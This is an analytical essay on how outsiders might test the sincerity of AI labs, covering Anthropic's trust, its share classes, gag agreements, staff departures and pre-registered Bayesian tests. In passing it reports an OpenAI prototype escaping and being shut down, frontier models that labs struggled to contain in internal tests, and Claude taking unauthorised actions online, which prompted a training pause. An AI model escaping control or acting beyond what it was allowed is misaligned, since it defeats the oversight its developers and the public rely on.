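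Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets out the original plan, under which the trustees would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three. They can now elect four of seven. The trust must also receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors.

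Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. The trust can probably do so only through the directors it elects. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic's share prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

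For much of 2026 the trust did not have its board majority. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders, and one seat empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so he could have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not. Finding a good director takes time, but a trust that expected to disagree with management would have had a strong reason to fill the seat quickly.

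The trust's membership has also changed. Its first five trustees included Christiano. In October 2026 the four serving trustees were a global health executive, a national security specialist, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Independent trustees from other fields can still ask hard questions, but they depend more on management to explain the answers.

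There is no public record of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust opposing the company's management. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the company has never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked, and Samin also called the trust weak. But the lack of open conflict doesn't necessarily mean the trust is weak, because managers may drop plans they expect the trustees to resist.

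Trustees also have a reason to avoid open fights, which can backfire. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors decided not to renew the licence of the firm that sold its ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, the parent company, Unilever, overrode them and gave the firm permanent rights to sell there. Fried thinks that in 2023 OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

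Anthropic could show that its trust matters without staging a dispute between the trust and management. It could publish the trust agreement, which was still private when loops wrote, and a yearly list of the trust's requests and management's responses. An outside reviewer could confirm any entries too sensitive to publish.

### What the share listing changed

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of shares:

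| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | Has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | Shares the remaining 49.9% |
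| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Has no vote unless the law requires one |

Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure. Fried called it a kill switch and thought it made the arrangement workable, because trustees who feared removal would not push investors too far.

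The listing gave the founders much more influence over that switch. Public investors can no longer outvote them on general matters, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust is therefore better protected from impatient investors but more exposed to the people it is supposed to oversee. This helps if the main danger is investors' greed, but it does little about leaders who have deceived themselves and whose staff agree with them.

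Anthropic is also using an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominations committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust still chooses its own directors. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two of them: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

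Keeping control reveals little about the founders' motives, because they would want it whether they feared that investors would demand reckless releases or just liked being in charge. The practice is also common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

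The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is more informative. Each owned about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so each would keep about $4 billion. Keeping the promise would be good evidence against greed as a motive but not against a love of power, because the founders' special share keeps its votes however many ordinary shares they give away.

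The founders' control is not permanent, because the special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. While the share exists, the trust could best show its independence by appointing a director whom the founders had opposed.

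### Promises not to criticise

Most employees can't vote against a chief executive as board members can, so they can only complain. Until 2024, both companies also restricted what some employees could say after leaving. On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned (vested equity), which for many people were worth more than everything else they owned.

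Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that he lied. But leaders who wanted to hear warnings about safety would have had good reason to check what their company made people sign. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

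Anthropic's terms were milder. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put promises not to criticise it in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied these promises to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed one could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people raising safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to mention it, though Anthropic had since released him.

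A lab deserves much more credit for lifting such a restriction before anyone exposes it than afterwards, just as it does for reporting an incident. Suppose that 40% of sincere labs and 10% of insincere ones would drop such terms unprompted. Dropping them would multiply the odds of sincerity by 4, and keeping them would multiply the odds by 60/90, or about 0.67. Once a newspaper has published the terms, perhaps 98% of sincere labs and 90% of insincere ones would drop them, which multiplies the odds by only 1.09. A lab that started with a 0.5 probability of sincerity and kept its terms until a newspaper exposed them would therefore end up at 0.42, even if it then released everyone from them.

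Anthropic acted after OpenAI's embarrassment but, by its own account, before critics publicised Anthropic's terms. If 80% of sincere labs and 60% of insincere ones would have done that, the probability that Anthropic is sincere ends at 0.47. Anthropic comes out slightly better than OpenAI, mainly because of the timing. OpenAI's threat to people's shares is another reason to judge it more harshly.

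Both companies have since made it easier for employees to speak. Anthropic's current safety policy forbids employment agreements that would stop anyone from raising safety concerns, and some state laws now protect whistleblowers. As a result, silence from departing employees is somewhat more reassuring now than it was in 2023.

### What a resignation can reveal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement. He expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed this. It doesn't prove he was right about OpenAI, but he had worked there and had good reason to think carefully before risking so much.

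Jan Leike was more specific when he resigned the next month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and complaining that his team lacked computing power. Kokotajlo told Fortune that by August only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI remained. If normal turnover is 15% a year, a group of that size would lose four or five people, not 14, so something was probably driving these researchers away.

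It may not have been dishonesty. Researchers who want to slow down will leave a company that openly wants to move faster, even if its leaders have never misled them. OpenAI had also disbanded Leike's team, and Anthropic, which hired him, was a rival with money to spend. The following signs would help to distinguish the explanations:

| What outsiders might observe | Leaders misled their staff | Staff and leaders disagreed openly |
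|---|---|---|
| Reasons people give for leaving | Particular promises or reports that were false | Priorities, speed or the size of the risk |
| Who leaves | Also people who shared the leaders' views on risk | Mostly people who wanted more caution |
| Internal records | Differ from what leaders told staff or the public | Show the same arguments that leaders made publicly |

Leike's account fits both columns. He described a long-running disagreement about priorities, and his complaint about missing computing power concerned a promise. The directors who dismissed Altman mostly gave reasons from the first column.

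The departures of 2026 are harder to interpret. Axios reported that by August OpenAI had lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment, had also left, as had Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, after less than a year. The loss of so many senior people raises questions, but Axios did not report why each of them left, and senior people at AI companies have many attractive offers. A public statement from any of them would be more informative than the number of departures, especially if it described a specific decision and what the leaders had said about it.

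Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He didn't cite a specific decision, so his letter is weak evidence about Anthropic's leaders.

### What staying can reveal

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

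Anthropic's shares had begun trading five days earlier, so employee shareholders had a financial reason to keep such fears quiet. That makes the fears more believable, although rumours of a frighteningly powerful model can also attract investors. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or a few thousand, and most readers can't find out which.

The report is better evidence about the staff than about their leaders. If the models are dangerous, employees could easily be frightened even when their leaders are acting in good faith, and a company where people can voice such doubts may be healthier than one where they can't. How the leaders respond matters more. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Neither company committed itself to anything in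 its response. If either one releases such a model within months, it should publish the main internal objections and explain what changed.

Someone who has these fears and stays may trust the leaders to act on them, hope to do more good inside than outside, or be waiting to sell their shares. The same doubt applies to the employees who demanded Altman's return in 2023. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. Their letter was therefore much weaker evidence of Altman's honesty than one might assume from the number of signatures.

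Anthropic's listing could help show whether employees stay because they trust the company or because of their shares, which will be easier to sell once any restrictions on early sales end. If safety staff sell most of their shares and stay, money was probably not what kept them. If many sell, leave and then describe problems they had known about for years, observers should give less weight to the earlier silence of those who stayed.

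An outside firm could already survey the Anthropic employees who can read each complete Risk Report, anonymously, and publish the totals. It would ask whether they agree with the report's conclusion and whether they know of anything false that management has told the public. OpenAI could arrange the same survey for staff who see its full safety results. The answers would reveal no trade secrets, and leaders who had been honest with their staff would have little to fear from the second question.

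## Tests that each camp has named in advance

An anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff would do little to settle the disagreement between critics and defenders unless they had said beforehand which answers would change their minds. Critics could attribute a reassuring result to fear of being identified, and defenders could attribute an alarming one to a few unhappy employees. Some people have named in advance the actions that would change their minds, and the labs have since taken a few of those actions.

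### Seven actions with odds attached

The most detailed tests come from the September 2026 LessWrong post that argues against treating the labs leniently. Its author wants much more public pressure on the labs, but offers to argue for a less hostile attitude if they take certain actions. The author lists seven, starting with the one that would be hardest to explain without good faith, and estimates the chance that at least one leading lab will take each within a year. About nine months of that year remain.

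| Action | Chance given | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently support an American bill to pause AI development within three years, conditional on an international agreement | 1% | No sign of it |
| Spend more than 1% of training compute on elicitation, and apply a sixfold buffer to danger thresholds in outside evaluations | 5% | Outsiders lack the figures to score it |
| Give up any right to approve what outside evaluators publish | 10% | Anthropic did this in October, unless a right to redact counts as approval |
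| Multiply each lab's funding of the Frontier Model Forum by more than 100 | 30% | Outsiders would need each lab's contribution before and after |
| Publish an account of an incident before any outsider discovers it | 20% | OpenAI's September incident may qualify, if no outsider noticed it first |
| Back a law that binds the lab against its commercial interests and that it used to oppose | 40% | Not yet, and too vague to score cleanly |
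| Support the AI Kill Switch Act | 60% | No endorsement has come to light |

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Under the buffer, which Anthropic's first scaling policy applied to its own tests, a lab must act while a model is still well below the danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum is a safety body that the labs fund.

No lab looks likely to pass the first test soon. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the call for a global pause that Axios attributed to his company in June. The bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in September is a poor substitute for the one in the post because it would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A lab could therefore oppose it and still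 support a conditional pause.

The Kill Switch Act is a much easier test. Congressman Ted Lieu's office says the bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the government match its response to the severity of an incident. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A lab that waits much longer to take a position may avoid the test.

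Amodei's November essay outlines federal legislation that would let the government block the release of a dangerous model, as well as its training or use inside a company. Anthropic would arguably pass the test about a binding law if it backed such a bill, which would include something close to what it resisted in 2024, when it asked California to drop a power to act before any harm occurred. The outline alone is not enough, because there is no bill yet to vote on.

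The seven probabilities add up to 1.66, so the author expected the labs to take one or two of these actions in a year. They have arguably taken two in three months, and the author had given those two only a 10% and a 20% chance. Perhaps the labs are behaving better than the author expected, and the author should be a little less hostile to them. But the author may have meant something stricter, because four labs had already given up the right to approve METR's Frontier Risk Report earlier in the year, before the author gave such a concession a 10% chance.

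Readers also can't tell from the forecasts how much each action should change their minds. If the 60% for the Kill Switch Act is applied to a single lab that is as likely to be sincere as not, it could mean that 90% of sincere labs and 30% of insincere ones would support the bill, or that 60% of both would.

### What people asked of Anthropic

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who had assessed the White House pledges, published about twenty requests to Anthropic. He thought Anthropic was the best of the leading labs on safety and chose it because it was the most likely to listen. He wrote that a list for any other lab would include most of the same requests and many more.

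| Request | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its models | Stein-Perlman marked this one done |
| Give METR and the British and American government testers good access before release, and let them publish | Mostly done for METR; Anthropic reportedly turned the British institute away from one model |
| Publish updates on risk assessments about once a quarter | Nearly done: the policy requires a report every three to six months |
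| Release everyone from promises not to criticise the company, and stop using them | Mostly done, though the current policy protects only safety concerns |
| Publish the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The agreement was still private in October |
| Stop opposing good policy | Too vague to score |

An Anthropic employee replied that the company could not carry out many of the requests. He wrote that no auditors or auditing standards for AI safety existed yet, and that it was not much use telling a company to do more of something when it had already weighed the downsides. His answer was reasonable in 2024, but the obstacle was temporary, since METR's staff had desks in Anthropic's offices two years later. If the request had set a deadline of "within a year of a qualified group offering", Anthropic could not have objected that no such group existed yet, and everyone would have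 known when to check whether it had complied.

Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch site also listed good commitments that no lab had made at the time. One was to stop deploying a model once it had demonstrably tried to escape. In July 2026 OpenAI's prototype did escape, and OpenAI shut it down. Stein-Perlman had anticipated the danger, but his commitment would not have applied because it covered only deployed models, and OpenAI had never deployed the prototype. He also suggested that a lab reluctant to act alone could promise to do something if it got assurance that every other leading lab would do it too, and explain what would count as assurance.

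Around the end of 2024, a member of the Anthropic team that looks for the company's own mistakes asked the public what it should do differently. Some answers called for large gestures. One person wanted Anthropic to record everything inside the company and publish it ten years later. They also wanted it to plan in advance what sacrifices it could make to show it was sincere. If its leaders ever needed to convince the world of a danger, they could then, for example, offer to give up their own wealth and power in return for a particular policy. Someone who replied in mid-2025 agreed that the option was worth having but asked what concrete steps Anthropic should take now. He also guessed that American courts could obtain the recordings long before the ten years were up.

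The best test in that discussion was much smaller. Anthropic had advertised that it would match employees' donations of shares three to one, and some people had supported the company partly for that reason. A critic had heard that Anthropic had cut the match, and he thought there was a close to 50% chance that the cut applied even to early employees. He said that if early employees still had their old terms, Anthropic would have done nothing to forfeit the goodwill the match had earned. Another participant then confirmed that employees who joined before about mid-2024 still had the three-to-one match. The critic had asked a factual question and said beforehand how unsure he was and what the answer would mean to him.

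### Sceptics, staff and the man in charge

People who doubt the labs' talk of catastrophe tend to ask different questions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers an earlier essay by Amodei and argues that readers should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough" to stop giving him so much power. Karpf objects to the industry policing itself, and he points out that the company calling for a slower race is the one winning it. Proof that Amodei is sincere would not answer that objection, but one can infer that a transfer of power would, for example to a regulator that could overrule Anthropic and had done so at least once.

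Heidy Khlaaf complained that the Mythos announcement was vague, which implies another test that a lab could pass by publishing the evidence for its next warning. She has not explicitly said that this would change her opinion of Anthropic.

The clearest tests set by people inside the labs are private. One Anthropic employee has written down what would make them quit, and Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky says he has a document describing when he would favour a unilateral pause. Amodei has said publicly that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what finding would persuade him. The 2023 promise that Samin criticised has the same gap.

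### Judging cynics by how things end up

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never given the policy any credence. He asked readers to stop being surprised each time his cynicism proved right, and to "tally only how things *end up*". He told them not to declare him wrong because of a promise that nobody had yet kept or an arguable sign of hope.

A LessWrong reader who wanted to give Yudkowsky credit looked for a written prediction that Anthropic's policy would prove empty. The reader found only warnings that company policies would not be enough, and pointed out that a policy can be inadequate without being empty. Another participant remembered Yudkowsky making such predictions, loudly and clearly, to Anthropic staff at a 2024 gathering, with thirty or more people in the room. The reader accepted that those present should count this in his favour,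 but everyone else had only a two-year-old recollection, which left out exactly what he had predicted, how confidently, and what else he had predicted that evening. The reader thought Mikhail Samin had a stronger claim to credit because he had published his case that Anthropic was untrustworthy three months before the company dropped the promise.

The reader also distinguished Yudkowsky's statement about what he used to believe from a claim to be a good forecaster. The statement needs hardly any proof, since people are the best authorities on their own past opinions, but anyone who wants others to trust their next forecast needs a record that strangers can check.

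Critics of Anthropic's vague thresholds had the same problem. After the rewrite, several said the vagueness had been obvious all along. When a commenter asked for examples from the time, preferably with better criteria, one critic answered that he had thought it privately, and that finding safe criteria was the job of the people building the technology. He was right that it was their job, but because he hadn't voiced his concern at the time, nobody can check that he foresaw the problem.

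Yudkowsky's rule guards against the common mistake of giving labs credit for promises that have not yet been tested. A new promise attracts praise at once, but its test may be years away, so anyone who counts promises as they arrive will think far too well of the people who make them. Observers who decided in 2023 that Anthropic's policy had refuted the cynics were judging it before it had been tested.

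The trouble is that "how things end up" has no date. A lab can break a promise on any day, and the matter is then closed in the cynic's favour. It can never finish keeping one. Take two labs, one with a 10% chance of breaking a certain promise in any year and one with a 40% chance:

| | Fairly honest lab | Less honest lab | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the promise within one year | 10% | 40% | Favours the less honest lab by 4 to 1 |
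| Breaks it within ten years | 65% | 99% | Favours the less honest lab by 1.5 to 1 |
| Keeps it for ten years | 35% | 0.6% | Favours the honest lab by about 58 to 1 |

A cynic who predicts that a lab will break its promise "in the end" will, given enough time, be right about both an honest lab and a dishonest one, so the prediction does little to tell them apart. Keeping the promise for ten years would be strong evidence of honesty if doing so was inconvenient throughout, but the cynic could always dismiss it because the lab might break its word in the eleventh year. The outcome the cynic fears most would also leave nobody to check the prediction. By Yudkowsky's principle of conservation of expected evidence, if breaking the promise by some date would confirm the cynic's view, keeping it until that date must weaken that view.

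### A pledge from a critic comes due

In April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would use the existence of worse labs as an excuse to go forward almost regardless of risk. He said that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period "in a way that is importantly costly", he would have been wrong. He promised to say so publicly if that happened and asked readers to remind him.

By 1 September, Anthropic had paused some reinforcement learning after its models took unauthorised actions online. The company had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its safeguards (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). The pause was temporary, followed accidents and came after OpenAI's (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). These facts make it a weak candidate for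 evidence of good faith.

The second is better. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

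It is disputed whether the six-week delay was "extended" and "importantly costly". Amodei called it very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who want governments to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown, estimate that it delayed dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Their model gives a median of two or three days, which they think is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Most of the progress continues during the delay because Anthropic keeps doing research.

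They were more impressed that Amodei said Anthropic would try out a 14-day wait before using a new model to help develop the next, though this sounds like a smaller step. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI took over more of its research, the waits would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait would recur with each new model, whereas Anthropic delays pretraining once.

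These estimates measure how much time the world gains, not what Anthropic thought it was giving up. If Amodei expected to lose six weeks of his lead, he was making a real sacrifice even if it achieved almost nothing.

Nobody outside Anthropic can yet be sure that its six-week pause in pretraining is a sacrifice, either. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would expose a fake delay. That is some protection, but employees might not regard a pause that happened to fit the schedule as a fraud worth exposing.

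Mowshowitz's two conditions include no numbers, so he could honestly say either that they were met or that they weren't. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that sets it back in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Anyone could have applied his pledge if it had specified, for example, a three-month halt to all training of Anthropic's largest models while at least one rival continued.

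### Where the camps overlap

The table covers six actions and the four camps. "Stated" means that at least one person in the camp has made a statement that supports the entry, and "inferred" means that the entry follows from the camp's other arguments. No camp has a spokesperson, so one member's statement doesn't commit the others.

| Action | Advocates of a halt | Safety researchers who work with labs | Sceptics | Labs' staff and defenders |
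|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit outside evaluators and let them publish | Counts (stated) | Counts (stated) | Counts if the lab doesn't choose them (inferred) | Counts (stated) |
| Back a law that restricts the lab itself | Counts (stated) | Counts (stated) | Suspect as a bid for favourable rules (stated) | Counts (stated) |
| Delay training for a few weeks | Achieves too little (stated) | Counts somewhat (stated) | Could be publicity (inferred) | Counts (stated) |
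| Support a conditional pause bill | Counts most (stated) | Probably counts (inferred) | Counts little (inferred) | A pause is undesirable (stated) |
| Refuse a government contract on principle | Counts little (inferred) | Counts (inferred) | Counts for present harms (inferred) | Counts (stated) |
| Publish essays about the danger | Doesn't count (stated) | Counts a little (inferred) | No reason to trust the lab with power (stated) | Counts (inferred) |

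Outside evaluation has the widest support. The LessWrong author lists the freedom to publish as strong evidence, and Lifland supports a legal requirement for embedded evaluators. Stein-Perlman asked for something similar in 2024, and Amodei has volunteered for it. The remaining disagreement is over who picks the evaluators, which a government could settle by assigning them.

The next test is whether a lab supports a binding law, though David Sacks would take that support as proof of bad faith. He and the LessWrong author might still agree on particular cases, since Anthropic would be unlikely to seek regulatory capture through a law that hurt it more than its competitors.

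The camps disagree much more about a pause. Its advocates consider support for one the best evidence of good faith a lab could give. Amodei thinks a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. If he means that, a sincere person with his beliefs would also refuse to support one, and advocates who count his refusal heavily against his honesty are really objecting to his beliefs.

Some people don't fit into one camp. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate, yet he gave it real credit for standing up to the Pentagon. He is more hopeful that labs will take a stand now than that they will keep promises to take one later.

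### How a good test goes bad

Naming a test changes the behaviour it was supposed to measure. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI companies, examining how hard each signal is to fake and how its meaning changes once companies know it is rewarded. For example, before anyone is watching for an action, 40% of sincere labs and 10% of insincere ones might take it, a ratio of 4. After influential critics promise to reward it, those figures might rise to 60% and 45%, reducing the ratio to 1.3. This is good for safety because more labs are doing something useful, but the action is now much weaker evidence that a lab is sincere.

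The Frontier Model Forum item would be easy to game. A lab that had been giving $100,000 a year could pass by giving $11 million, a negligible amount for a company worth over a trillion dollars. Such a test should set the sum as a share of the lab's spending.

When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but sees how it could mislead. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice for that reason. A rival could then adopt it to attract recruits who never much cared about it, and outsiders could conclude that the rival had come to care more about safety.

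Rosenstock cautions that a signal can mislead people even if nobody intended it to, so someone can question what an action shows without accusing the lab of bad faith.

Critics can also undermine a test by making it stricter after a lab has passed it. The redactions in METR's case are important, and critics who had objected to them before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR are entitled to keep pressing the point. Critics who had asked only for an end to vetoes should acknowledge that Anthropic ended them before raising the redactions. Otherwise labs learn that they gain nothing by making concessions, and the next concession will be harder to get.

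Observers should sometimes raise the bar. The LessWrong author argues that they should demand more as the race intensifies, because closer scrutiny will push labs towards tactics they can defend if caught. This implies that insincere labs have become more likely to take the listed actions, which would make those actions weaker evidence of good faith. The author can fairly apply this argument to future actions. Applying it to an action the lab has already taken requires some sign that the pressure had grown by then.

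Friendly observers make the opposite mistake of praising the minimum. The LessWrong author notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more than Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and fears that this earns them too much gratitude. A lab can disclose more than its rivals and still disclose very little. But the author also worries that pressure could fall hardest on the more open labs, and Stein-Perlman's list shows how that happens. He made twenty demands of Anthropic because he expected it to listen. He made no demands of the labs he thought were worse, so they could not fail to meet any.

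### Writing a test down

A critic and a defender can avoid most of this by agreeing on a test before they know the result. They need a question that a stranger could answer, a date, someone to score it, and estimates of how likely each result is from a sincere lab and from an insincere one. Those estimates should account for the possibility that the lab reads the test.

Anthropic's training delay would make a good first case, because the open question about it is factual. METR has staff inside the company, and Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by February. So the test could be: by 28 February 2027, will METR publicly confirm that Anthropic could have started pretraining in November, and that it did not start before January? The two people might settle on these invented figures:

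| Result on 28 February | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Critic who starts at 0.2 | Neutral observer at 0.5 | Defender who starts at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR confirms both points | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| METR says nothing on the matter | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| METR reports that either point is false | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The last three columns show how strongly each person would believe that Anthropic is sincere after each result. Silence has its own row because it is the most likely result and the easiest to argue about later. METR might say nothing because it was busy with other work, so silence should lower those beliefs only a little. The table includes a small chance of a bad result from a sincere lab to allow for honest confusion, such as teams understanding a schedule differently.

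If METR confirms the delay, the critic has to admit that Anthropic is now slightly more likely than not to be sincere. If METR finds that the chips were never going to be free in November, the defender's probability that Anthropic is sincere drops from 0.8 to just above 0.5. They would still disagree after either result, but the gap between their estimates would have narrowed or shifted, and each could hold the other to the figures.

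They should post the test somewhere with a public date and not change its wording afterward. The critic may decide in January that the real issue is whether the weights became more secure during those six weeks. That is a good question, but it belongs in a second test with its own date.
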